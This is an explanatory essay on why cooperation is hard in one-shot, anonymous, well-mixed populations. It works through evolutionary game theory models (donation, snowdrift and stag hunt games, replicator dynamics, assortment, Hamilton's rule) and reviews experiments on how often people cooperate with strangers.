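# Why cooperation is hardest in one-shot, anonymous, well-mixed interactions, and what makes it easier

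## The cooperation dilemma and how strategies spread

In evolutionary biology and game theory, cooperation means giving something up so that another individual gains more than the cooperator loses. Defection means declining to do so. Meerkats cooperate when they stand guard while others feed, yeast cells when they release an enzyme their neighbours can use, and countries when they cut their emissions. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, list these among many examples of a social dilemma, in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member does even better by defecting while the others cooperate.

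Models of cooperation often start with one-shot, anonymous interactions in a well-mixed population, where cooperation does badly. One-shot means that two players meet for a single decision and do not expect to meet again. Anonymous means that neither player knows anything about the other, and their choices leave no record for later partners. Well-mixed means that every member of the population is equally likely to meet, and to copy, every other. Working out how badly cooperation does in this setting, and what would help, requires a game and an account of how behaviour spreads.

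### The donation game

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. The table shows the earnings of the player whose choice is on the left when b = 3 and c = 1.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more either way, because a defector avoids the cost of cooperating and neither choice changes what the partner gives. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Both players then earn 0, although they would earn 2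 each if both cooperated.

To compare the donation game with other games, we can label the four payoffs: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and P the punishment for mutual defection. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In the donation game, the gain from defecting is the same whether the partner cooperates or defects, but in other prisoner's dilemmas it can differ.

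### Snowdrifts and stags

Some social dilemmas are less harsh than this. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes the snowdrift game as two people in a car behind a blocked road. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the car. Clearing the road takes effort c, which they split if both shovel, and getting home is worth b to each, whoever does the work. The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. A hunter who chases a hare is sure of a modest meal, while a stag is worth more but takes two hunters. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the payoffs at 3 for hunting hare, 4 for a shared stag, and 0 for hunting stag alone. He finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

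| Payoff to a player | Donation game | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cooperates with a defector (S) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects against a cooperator (T) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect (P) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The snowdrift column again uses b = 3 and c = 1. A player's best reply is to shovel if his partner stays put and to stay put if his partner shovels. Cooperators therefore do well when they are scarce, and the population settles into a mixture. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give the stable share of cooperators as 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80% with these numbers. The average payoff is then 2.4, compared with 2.5 if everyone shovelled, so a mild dilemma remains. If the cost is above b but below 2b, shovelling alone leaves a player worse off than if nobody shovelled,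 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In the stag hunt, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is certain to stay, so the difficulty is trusting that the partner will stay. With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same.

So when animals or people help one another, their behaviour does not by itself need a special explanation. If shovelling gets the shoveller home, we should expect some shovelling. Cooperation is most puzzling when the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and the hard part in the field is often working out which game the individuals are playing.

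### Copying in place of reasoning

Classical game theory assumes that each player analyzes the whole situation, including the other player's analysis. Traulsen and Hauert point out that this quickly leads to a regress in which A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, who is thinking about B. Players in the donation game can avoid the regress because defection gives them a higher payoff whatever their partner does, but players in the stag hunt cannot, because their best choice depends on what their partner does.

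In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price treated payoff as reproductive success and dropped the assumption that players reason about their choices. In their model, each individual has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more spread because the individuals using them leave more offspring. The same mathematics covers culture if people copy whoever is doing better, which also takes very little intelligence.

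For a very large, well-mixed population with two strategies, the result is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

Here x is the fraction of cooperators, and π_C and π_D are the current average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The strategy that currently earns more spreads at a rate proportional to its lead. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when one type is missing, because individuals can switch only by copying someone who uses the other strategy. In a half-and-half population playing the donation game, cooperators average 0.5 and defectors 1.5, so the fraction of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. It keeps falling because defectors earn 1 more than cooperators at every mixture. In the snowdrift game, the two strategies earn the same at 80% cooperators, and the population stays there. In the stag hunt, stag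 hunting takes over if more than 75% of the population hunts stag, and hare hunting takes over if less than 75% does.

The replicator equation can also describe how people imitate each other. Schlag proved in 1998 that it arises when each person compares last round's earnings with those of someone chosen at random and, if the other person earned more, switches to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts. Other learning rules yield other equations, and more sophisticated rules are not always better at eliminating bad strategies. Under the replicator equation, every strictly dominated strategy dies out if all strategies are present at the start. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2011 that such strategies can survive when people also consider options that nobody is using. Their result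 requires a larger set of strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors with a slightly worse copy of paper added. When people can only cooperate or defect, all these rules lead to defection.

Imitation alone cannot introduce a behaviour that nobody shows. Under the equation, a population of only cooperators would therefore stay that way forever, but a single defector would be enough to start the decline of cooperation. Even so, the equation is still the most widely used in the field after half a century, according to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025).

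### Evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative, such as defection by a single individual, can displace it by selection. Under Maynard Smith's test, the established strategy must earn more against itself than the alternative earns against it. If the two tie, the established strategy must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

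The rule about ties is needed because newcomers can sometimes invade a Nash equilibrium. In a population where everybody earns 1, a newcomer might also earn 1, while two newcomers who meet earn 2 each. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the old way is a Nash equilibrium. But newcomers are at no disadvantage while they are rare, and they start to spread as soon as a few of them meet.

In the donation game, defection passes on the first part because a defector among defectors earns 0, while a cooperator among them loses 1. Cooperation fails it because a cooperator among cooperators earns 2, while a defector among them earns 3.

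### Small populations and luck

Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategies spread. The Moran process is a useful model of this. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random member, so the population size N stays constant. Without new mutations, one strategy must eventually take over the whole population. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it does so starting from a single mutant.

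If the strategies made no difference to fitness, each of the N individuals would have the same chance of founding the whole future population, so a lone mutant would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours the mutant's takeover if its probability is higher than that, even if it is still small. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* considers a repeated game in a population of 100 in which everyone always defects. A single player of tit-for-tat, who copies the partner's previous move, takes over with probability 0.013. This is more than 1/100, but the newcomer's line still dies out almost 99 times in 100.

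Most formulas for fixation probabilities assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces or gets copied. In the Moran process, fitness is 1 − s plus s times the payoff, where s is the intensity of selection. With s = 0.01, payoffs of 2 and 3 become fitnesses of 1.01 and 1.02. A common model of imitation has a similar intensity parameter. If a cooperator who earned −1 compares herself with a defector who earned 3, she switches with probability 51% at an intensity of 0.01 and 98% at an intensity of 1. Weak selection makes the algebra tractable, but conclusions based on it may not hold when payoffs outweigh other influences.

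Whether a strategy is stable also depends on population size. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed that a strategy is stable in a population of size N only if selection opposes both the first step of an invasion and the complete takeover. In one of their examples, two strategies both pass Maynard Smith's test. Under the finite-population definition, however, only the first is stable in populations of up to 12 individuals, both are stable from 13 to 52, and only the second is stable from 53 upwards.

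### Resisting, invading, prevailing

Cooperation can succeed in at least three senses. Cooperators may resist defectors once cooperation is common, they may invade when they are rare, or they may outnumber defectors over a long period with occasional mutation or experimentation.

In large populations, each test compares what cooperators and defectors earn at a particular mix of the two. Cooperators resist invasion by defectors if R > T, because when nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator earns about R and a defector about T.

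In an infinite population, a rare cooperator meets only defectors, so it can invade only if S > P. In a finite population, the descendants of a cooperator that spreads by chance also meet each other, on average a third of the time over the course of the invasion. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over therefore exceeds 1/N if cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up a third of the population, which means R + 2S > T + 2P. For games with a watershed, like the stag hunt, this is the one-third rule, which requires the watershed to lie below one third. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Lessard and Ladret with proving the rule for a very broad class of the models used in population genetics. The rule depends on selection being weak relative to population size. Once s times N is large, a strategy that loses when rare has practically no chance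 of taking over, as in an infinite population. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* therefore derives its results under the condition that this product shrinks to zero.

Over the long run, cooperators are the majority on average if they earn more than defectors in a half-and-half population, that is, if R + S > T + P. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that this holds at any mutation rate and any intensity of selection, as long as payoffs from different partners add up and only payoff differences affect who spreads. The standard Moran process meets the second requirement only under weak selection. Small populations need a correction because individuals don't play against themselves, so each cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. In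 a snowdrift game with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1, cooperators are the majority on average in populations of 19 or more and the minority in populations of 17 or fewer.

The next table applies the large-population tests to the games above, and to stag hunts with a more valuable stag.

| Game | Resists when common (R > T) | Beats 1/N when rare (R + 2S > T + 2P) | Prevails in the long run (R + S > T + P) |
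|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | no | no | no |
| Snowdrift game | no | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt, stag worth 4 | yes | no | no |
| Stag hunt, stag worth 7 | yes | no | yes |
| Stag hunt, stag worth 10 | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these results apply only over very long times. In the snowdrift game, the expected wait for one strategy to take over completely grows exponentially with population size, and until then the population fluctuates around its stable mixture. In a stag hunt under strong selection, the population can stay in one state for so long that the long-run average doesn't describe anything an observer would see in a lifetime.

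Papers also differ in what they mean by "selection favours cooperation". *Public goods games on any population structure*, which covers dilemmas in larger groups, uses the comparison with 1/N. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* also tests whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector. When mutations are rare, this is equivalent to testing whether cooperation is more common than defection in the long run. When a stag is worth 7, cooperation passes one of these tests and fails the other.

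The donation game has the same answer in every column because defecting gains 1 whatever the mix of partners. In other prisoner's dilemmas the gain can vary with the mix but is always positive, so cooperation fails all three tests there too. In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the answers differ between columns because the gain from defecting changes sign as cooperators become more common.

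## Why one-shot, anonymous, well-mixed play favours defection

Defectors win the donation game because they receive as much help as cooperators and give none. This equal help follows from the assumptions that players meet once, know nothing about each other and mix freely, not from the payoffs alone. Each assumption rules out a different way for help to come back to the helpers.

### The three assumptions

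In one-shot play, both players choose at the same time, and the continuation probability w (the chance that the same pair plays another round) is zero. A player therefore has no earlier move by this partner to react to and no later move to influence.

Anonymity requires that players not know their partner's identity or past, and that their choices leave no record. Without the second condition, a player who knows nothing about her partner may still have a reason to cooperate if people she meets later will hear about it.

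*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) describes a well-mixed population as a network in which every individual is linked to every other with equal weight. If the population is large, everyone's chance of meeting a cooperator equals the share of cooperators. The mixing must apply to whom people imitate as well as whom they meet, because the two groups can differ. For example, traders might deal with strangers from a whole region but copy only the merchants on their own street.

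Any one of the assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, two people in a laboratory can play many rounds over a computer network, each seeing only what the other did in their earlier rounds together and never learning who the other is. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* compares such games with repeated games between identified players, who cooperated more.

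A buyer who deals once with an online seller, after reading the seller's reviews, is in a one-shot game with a known record. Chen, Schick and colleagues (2012) model a similar situation in *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. Each individual samples the population and plays only with those in the sample whose reputation falls within its tolerance range. Reputation reflects how many partners someone has just cooperated with. Choosing partners this way promotes cooperation, most of all when the range is moderate. The population is well-mixed in that anyone can appear in anyone's sample, but individuals no longer play with random partners.

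Players can also have fixed neighbours and no memory. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein simulated 1,600 such players on a 40-by-40 grid in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. In each generation, every player plays one round with each of its four neighbours, then copies the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and those neighbours. In one run, a player scored only slightly more by defecting against a cooperator (T = 3.5) than by cooperating with one (R = 3). Half the players cooperated at the start. Cooperators soon survived only in a few small clusters, but these clusters then grew until cooperators were the majority.

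### From the assumptions to defection

The argument for defection has five premises.

1. Cooperating costs the cooperator c, and the whole benefit goes to the partner.
2. The partner can't respond, because both choose at the same moment and never meet again.
3. Nobody else can respond, because nobody else learns what happened.
4. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator.
5. Strategies that earn more spread, and everyone can copy everyone.

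The first four premises imply that cooperators and defectors receive the same help on average, so cooperators earn c less than defectors, whatever the proportion of each in the population. Given the fifth premise, defection then spreads until no cooperators remain.

Premise 4 is exact only in an infinite population. Suppose that i of the N individuals cooperate and that everyone is equally likely to play everyone else. A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but i of them cooperate. The average payoffs are:

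Cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

Defector: bi/(N − 1)

Defectors' payoff therefore exceeds cooperators' by c + b/(N − 1). This difference doesn't depend on the number of cooperators. With N = 100, b = 3 and c = 1, it is 1 + 3/99, or about 1.03.

| Cooperators out of 100 | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 99 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 1.98 |
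| 50 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −0.73 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average payoff is (b − c)i/N, which falls by 0.02 each time a cooperator becomes a defector. The first to switch raises her own payoff from 2 to 3 but lowers the payoffs of the other 99 by about 0.03 each, or 3 in total. Selection raises average fitness when each type's fitness is fixed, but here it can lower the average because a type's fitness depends on who else is in the population.

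A defector's lead over a cooperator is slightly more than the 1 that a player gains by switching to defection, because a cooperator's help goes only to others, including the defectors she competes with. This effect is larger in small populations. If the whole population is one cooperator and one defector, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 3, so the defector leads by 4.

### The extra help a cooperator needs

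We can see what would reverse this result by splitting a player's earnings into the part due to its own behaviour and the part due to others' behaviour, as Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) do in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*. In the donation game, a cooperator's own behaviour always loses it c, so it can do better than a defector only if others help it more. Cooperation spreads if this extra help is worth more than c.

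When cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect, the extra help depends only on who meets whom. Let a be a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. This is a measure of assortment that Bergstrom, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, named the index of assortativity. Cooperators then earn ab − c more than defectors, as Sobkowicz (2003) shows in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, so cooperation spreads if

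ab > c

In an infinite well-mixed population, a is zero and cooperators earn c less than defectors. In a finite one, a is −1/(N − 1) because a cooperator can't meet herself, which adds b/(N − 1) to the defectors' lead. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only if a is above one third. Suppose that half the population cooperates, and that each player meets its own type with probability 0.5 and otherwise a random member of the population. Cooperators then meet cooperators 75% of the time and defectors meet cooperators 25% of the time, so a is 0.5. Cooperators earn 1.25 and defectors earn 0.75.

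The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 for help among relatives. A gene for helping spreads if br > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r as the probability that a gene copy sampled from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient's genome. For full siblings r is 1/2 and for cousins it is 1/8, so with b = 3 and c = 1, the rule favours helping siblings but not cousins.

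Relatives tend to share a strategy, which makes kinship one source of assortment. Fletcher and Doebeli use a thought experiment to argue that kinship is not essential. Two different genes, A and B, each make a bacterium produce a costly enzyme that benefits its partner. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs bacteria that have neither gene with each other. Carriers of the same gene never help each other, but both genes spread because their carriers receive enzyme and the other bacteria don't.

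Nor do cooperators have to meet each other more often than chance if they can adjust their behaviour. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, trace how biologists widened Hamilton's r. By 1970 Hamilton himself had extended it from shared descent to genetic similarity of any origin. In 1985 David Queller replaced the partner's genes with the partner's behaviour. In Queller's version, a strategy spreads if

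Cov(G, P_others) × b > Cov(G, P_own) × c

Here G is 1 for individuals with the strategy and 0 for everyone else, P_others is how much help an individual's partners give, and P_own is how much the individual gives. The covariances increase as the strategy's users receive and give more help relative to everyone else. If users always help and nobody else ever does, the inequality reduces to ab > c.

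Suppose half the players in a population use tit-for-tat and half always defect, and random pairs play ten rounds with b = 4 and c = 1, the payoffs in one of Fletcher and Zwick's examples. Both types are equally likely to meet a tit-for-tat player, but tit-for-tat players receive help in 5 rounds on average and defectors in only 0.5. The extra help is worth 4.5 × 4 = 18. Tit-for-tat players also give help in 5.5 rounds on average, at a cost of 5.5, while defectors give none. Tit-for-tat players therefore score 12.5 more on average. If the pairs played only one round, both types would receive the same help on average, and tit-for-tat players would score 1 less because only they would give help.

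There is some dispute about how much this condition explains. Taylor and Nowak regard assortment as the consequence of a mechanism, while Fletcher and Doebeli treat it as the basic mechanism. The disagreement is largely verbal, since both pairs think the important question is what produces the assortment. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) makes a more substantial criticism. If partners are related and also respond to each other's behaviour, the effects of kinship and reciprocity interact, so we can't work them out separately and add them up. Fletcher and Doebeli's analysis does not track this interaction.

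Whether Hamilton's rule always holds also depends on how b and c are defined. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, shows that the rule always holds if b and c come from a regression on the population's fitness data, but can fail if they measure the difference an individual's act makes. The two definitions agree in the one-shot donation game because each act has the same cost and benefit whatever anyone else does.

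### How the assumptions shut out extra help

In one-shot play, the partner a cooperator helps has no later round in which to help her in return. If the pair may meet again, a population of tit-for-tat players can resist defectors when w > c/b, where w is the probability of another round, c is the helper's loss and b is the recipient's gain.

A cooperator could also receive extra help from other people who learn what she did, but anonymity rules this out. If players know a partner's reputation with probability q, this help can sustain cooperation only when q > c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains.

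Finally, cooperators could receive more help than defectors even if nobody adjusts their behaviour to their partner. If individuals interact with their neighbours and copy them, cooperators end up next to other cooperators, who help them. When everyone has k neighbours, one common model of local competition favours cooperation if b/c > k, where b is what the recipient gains and c is what the cooperator gives up. In a well-mixed population, cooperators can't cluster this way because everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

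Dropping one of the three assumptions doesn't guarantee more cooperation. If unconditional cooperators and defectors play ten rounds instead of one, all the payoffs grow tenfold, and so does the defectors' lead. Repetition can favour cooperation only if some players react to what their partners do.

Partial information may produce too little assortment for cooperation to spread, or enough only at some mixes of cooperators and defectors. In a model of Bergstrom's that Sobkowicz restates, everyone is labelled "cooperator" or "defector", and players pair up with someone who has the same label. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time. In a half-and-half population, cooperators meet cooperators 68% of the time, and defectors meet them 32% of the time. The difference, a, is 0.36, just above the one third needed when b = 3 and c = 1. But a falls to exactly one third when either a third or two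 thirds of the population cooperates, and it is lower outside that range. Cooperation therefore spreads only if its share of the population starts above one third, and it stops spreading at two thirds. When nearly everyone cooperates, most people labelled "defector" are mislabelled cooperators, so a correctly labelled defector usually gets a cooperator for a partner.

A similar limit applies when players choose partners by looking at their actual strategies. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert) models players who each inspect a random sample of candidates and pick one of their own type if there is one. For b = 3 and c = 1, the paper's formulas give a stable mixture of 79% cooperators when players sample two candidates, provided that cooperators start above 21%. With ten candidates, the stable share is 96% and the threshold is 4%. Full cooperation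 is never stable, because a lone defector finds only cooperators in its sample and earns 3 while they earn 2.

### Is this really the hardest setting?

Cooperators in a well-mixed population get as much help as defectors, but in some settings they get less. The index a is then negative, and cooperators trail by more than c. Fletcher and Doebeli show how harmful this can be with a public good, where a contribution benefits everyone in the group, including the contributor. Suppose that groups have two members and that a contribution costs 1 and yields 3, shared equally. A contributor gets back 1.5 from her own contribution, so she gains 0.5 by contributing, whatever her partner does. Cooperators therefore win in random pairs. But if every pair has exactly one cooperator, defectors win, because the cooperator earns 0.5 and her partner earns 1.5.

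Izquierdo and colleagues find the same reversal when each player searches a sample of candidates for a partner of the other type. In games where cooperating is always the better choice but T is above S, as in this example, a large enough sample creates a stable state in which nearly everyone defects.

Information can also put cooperators at this kind of disadvantage. Defectors who can recognize cooperators gain by seeking them out. Sobkowicz considers a variant of the label model in which cooperators refuse anyone who looks like a defector, while defectors accept everyone. If the labels are wrong more often than right, defectors earn more than cooperators at every mix of the two, whatever the values of b and c. Their lead is also larger than it would be without labels.

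The case for defection also depends on the payoffs. In a snowdrift game, players settle into a mixture of cooperation and defection even when they meet once, anonymously and at random. In a stag hunt, cooperation stays common if enough players already cooperate. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* points out that positive assortment is enough to make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in every symmetric game with two players and two strategies.

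Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, argue that costly altruism can evolve with almost no kinship if the environment pits defectors against each other. In the donation game, two defectors each earn 0. If they fight over resources instead, defection becomes less profitable as it spreads. This is a good reason to doubt that the donation game describes a given population in nature, but the derivation still holds for populations that it does describe.

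Premise 5 is also nearly false if people copy each other almost regardless of payoff, and the outcome then depends mostly on luck. The chances below are for 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1. The players compare payoffs in random pairs, imitate by the common rule with an intensity parameter, and very rarely try the other strategy at random.

| Intensity of selection | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over | Long-run share of cooperators |
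|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.95% | 1.05% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 0.1 | about 4 in a million | 10% | 0.004% |

Selection favours defection in every row but the first. At an intensity of 0.001, however, the population would still be cooperating almost half the time. So cooperation under these three assumptions does not prove that cooperators have a hidden benefit, unless we also know that payoffs have a real influence on who copies whom.

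Well-mixed play is therefore the hardest setting for cooperation only when compared with settings where cooperators are at least as likely as defectors to meet a cooperator. Even then, this is true only if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and a strategy's success affects how well it spreads.

### Escapes that change something else

One proposed solution, punishment, gives players a third action besides cooperating and defecting. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation as an interaction structure that allows selection to favour it, and punishment doesn't meet that definition. Taylor and Nowak argue that models of punishment rely on reciprocity. People who punish those who defected against them are using direct reciprocity, and people who punish those who defected against others are using indirect reciprocity.

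Optional participation can restore cooperation even when all three assumptions hold. Players may stay out of a group project for a fixed payoff, which is higher than they would get if everyone defected but lower than if everyone cooperated. When defectors are common, staying out gives the highest payoff. Once most people stay out, the remaining groups can be so small that a contributor's share of the return on her own contribution is at least as large as what she put in, and cooperation returns. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, and the cycle starts again. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) note in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* that optional participation can rescue cooperation in one-shot games if the returns are high, but can't make it stable. Because it gives players a third choice, it doesn't show what repetition, information or fixed neighbours do for players who can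 only cooperate or defect.

Kinship favours cooperation only if relatives interact more often than they would by chance or treat each other differently from non-relatives. They may recognize each other, so their interactions are not anonymous, or stay close to where they were born, so the population is not well-mixed.

Competition between groups can favour cooperation even if players meet once, anonymously and at random within their own group. In Taylor and Nowak's model, offspring join their parent's group, and a group that reaches its maximum size may split in two and replace another group. Defectors do better inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. With weak selection, rare splitting and many large groups, cooperation can evolve if b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With b = 3 and c = 1, the maximum group size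 must be less than twice the number of groups. The population as a whole is not well-mixed in this model, because individuals interact only within their own group.

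## Why people still cooperate once with strangers

When people play a one-shot, anonymous prisoner's dilemma for real money, roughly 30% to 60% of them cooperate, although each would earn more by defecting. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that people care about fairness or their partner's earnings, or that they misunderstand the game. Others think the tendency to cooperate evolved when strangers might well have met again and groups competed.

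### How often people cooperate

*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants. In the largest, 1,609 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each played a single game, and 47% to 64% cooperated, depending on the payoffs. In another experiment, people played eight games with different payoffs and didn't learn their partners' choices until the end. Students at the University of Nottingham cooperated 37% of the time, and Mechanical Turk workers 49%. A quarter of the students defected in all eight games, 8% always cooperated, and the rest cooperated in some games and defected in others.

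The table shows cooperation rates in four of the games. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points.

| Defecting against a cooperator (T) | Mutual defection (P) | Cooperating with a defector (S) | Students, eight games each | Workers, eight games each | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
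| 800 | 400 | 180 | 28% | 45% | 56% |

The game in the top row is almost a donation game in which a player who cooperates gives up about 100 points, the partner gains about 400, and everyone gets an extra 200 points.

People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Among workers who played only once, cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher when mutual defection paid 200 than when it paid 400. Raising the temptation to defect from 600 to 800 lowered cooperation by about 9 points among students and 11 among workers who played all eight games, but made no difference among people who played only one game. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice the temptation more when they see it change from game to game. Lowering the payoff for cooperating with a defector had no reliable effect in any of the experiments.

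This last result conflicts with a larger survey of earlier work. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained why cooperation rates differed between one-shot games, while temptation mattered more in games with a fixed number of rounds. In a post for LSE Business Review, Mengel illustrates low risk with the British game show *Golden Balls*, where two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk. Contestants split surprisingly often.

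However, that isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because P and S are equal. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed 73 of the games in Mengel's data and found that the effect of risk shrank by almost half when they kept only true prisoner's dilemmas. In the 36 games in which mutual cooperation also gave the highest joint payoff, the effect of risk was no longer significant, but the gain from mutual cooperation still mattered. The test is weak with so few games, but the controlled experiments are consistent with it. The main games in those experiments were all fairly risky, though, so Mengel may still be right that people cooperate more when they have almost nothing to lose.

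David Sally's 1995 review of 37 studies found an average cooperation rate of 47%, with rates ranging from 5% to 97%. Sally was studying the effect of conversation between players, and his average mixes different designs, so it may be close to the newer one-shot figures only by coincidence.

Experience also affects cooperation. In the eight-game experiment, people tended to cooperate less in later games even though nobody had told them how the earlier ones turned out. Thinking through several similar games was apparently enough to change their behaviour. Gächter and colleagues also review three experiments in which players met a new opponent each time and did see the results, which affected later cooperation in all three. But Mengel found that the risk and temptation in a game's payoffs affected experienced players at least as strongly as inexperienced ones.

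### Fairness, norms and confusion

One explanation is that people care about more than their own earnings. They may dislike unequal outcomes, value a high joint payoff, feel good about helping, or think of their partner as a teammate and ask what the team should do. Gächter and colleagues consider all of these motives plausible, but did not design their experiments to distinguish between them.

A dislike of inequality can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the top row of the table, a player gains 100 points by defecting against a cooperator but ends up 510 ahead of her partner. She would rather cooperate if each point she is ahead bothers her as much as losing 0.2 points. But if she expects her partner to defect, she will defect too, because cooperating would leave her with fewer points and behind her partner. Norms can work in a similar way if people feel bound to cooperate or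 expect others to punish them for defecting.

If this is right, people should cooperate more when they expect their partner to cooperate, and they do. Gächter and colleagues estimate that in the one-game experiment, a player certain that the partner would cooperate was about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one certain that the partner would defect. A player who cared only about money would defect whatever she expected. Part of the correlation could arise because people may assume that others will choose as they do. But Gächter and colleagues point to related experiments in which researchers changed people's expectations and found that cooperation changed too.

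Some people may also cooperate by mistake. A person who chose at random would cooperate half the time, which is close to the rates among Mechanical Turk workers. The options were labeled A and B, and most people who played once expected their partner to choose A, whether A meant cooperating or defecting and whatever the payoffs. Nearly a third of those who played eight games defected at least once when the temptation to defect was low but cooperated when it was high and the other incentives were the same.

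Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Before each game, participants had to correctly answer eight questions about how the choices affected both players' earnings. This shows they could read the payoff table, but not that they had realized that defecting always earned them more. Random choice also can't explain why cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation.

Even if people cooperate because they care about fairness or norms, we still need to know how they came to care. Evolutionary explanations try to answer this.

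### Treating a stranger as a possible partner

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that one-shot cooperation is a by-product of reciprocity. People can never be sure they won't meet a stranger again, especially in small societies where everyone travels on foot. If they cooperate and never meet the stranger again, they lose what they gave (c) once, but if they defect and do meet again, they may lose years of mutual help. Selection should therefore favour people who often make the smaller mistake to avoid the larger one.

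Delton and colleagues tested this by simulating populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Each agent meets a partner for either a single round or a longer series, and sees an imperfect cue about which it is. Agents who cooperate play tit-for-tat, and agents who defect do so in every round. The agents combine the cue with the true frequency of one-shot meetings to form the most accurate belief possible about whether they will meet again. At first, they always cooperate when they believe they will and almost never when they believe they won't, but both probabilities can evolve.

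In the main examples, half of all meetings are one-shot, b is three times c, and agents who believe a meeting is one-shot are wrong 16% of the time. These agents evolve to cooperate 96% of the time when repeated meetings last ten rounds on average, and 87% of the time when they last five. If clearer cues reduce the error rate to 7%, the agents still cooperate 47% of the time when repeated meetings average ten rounds.

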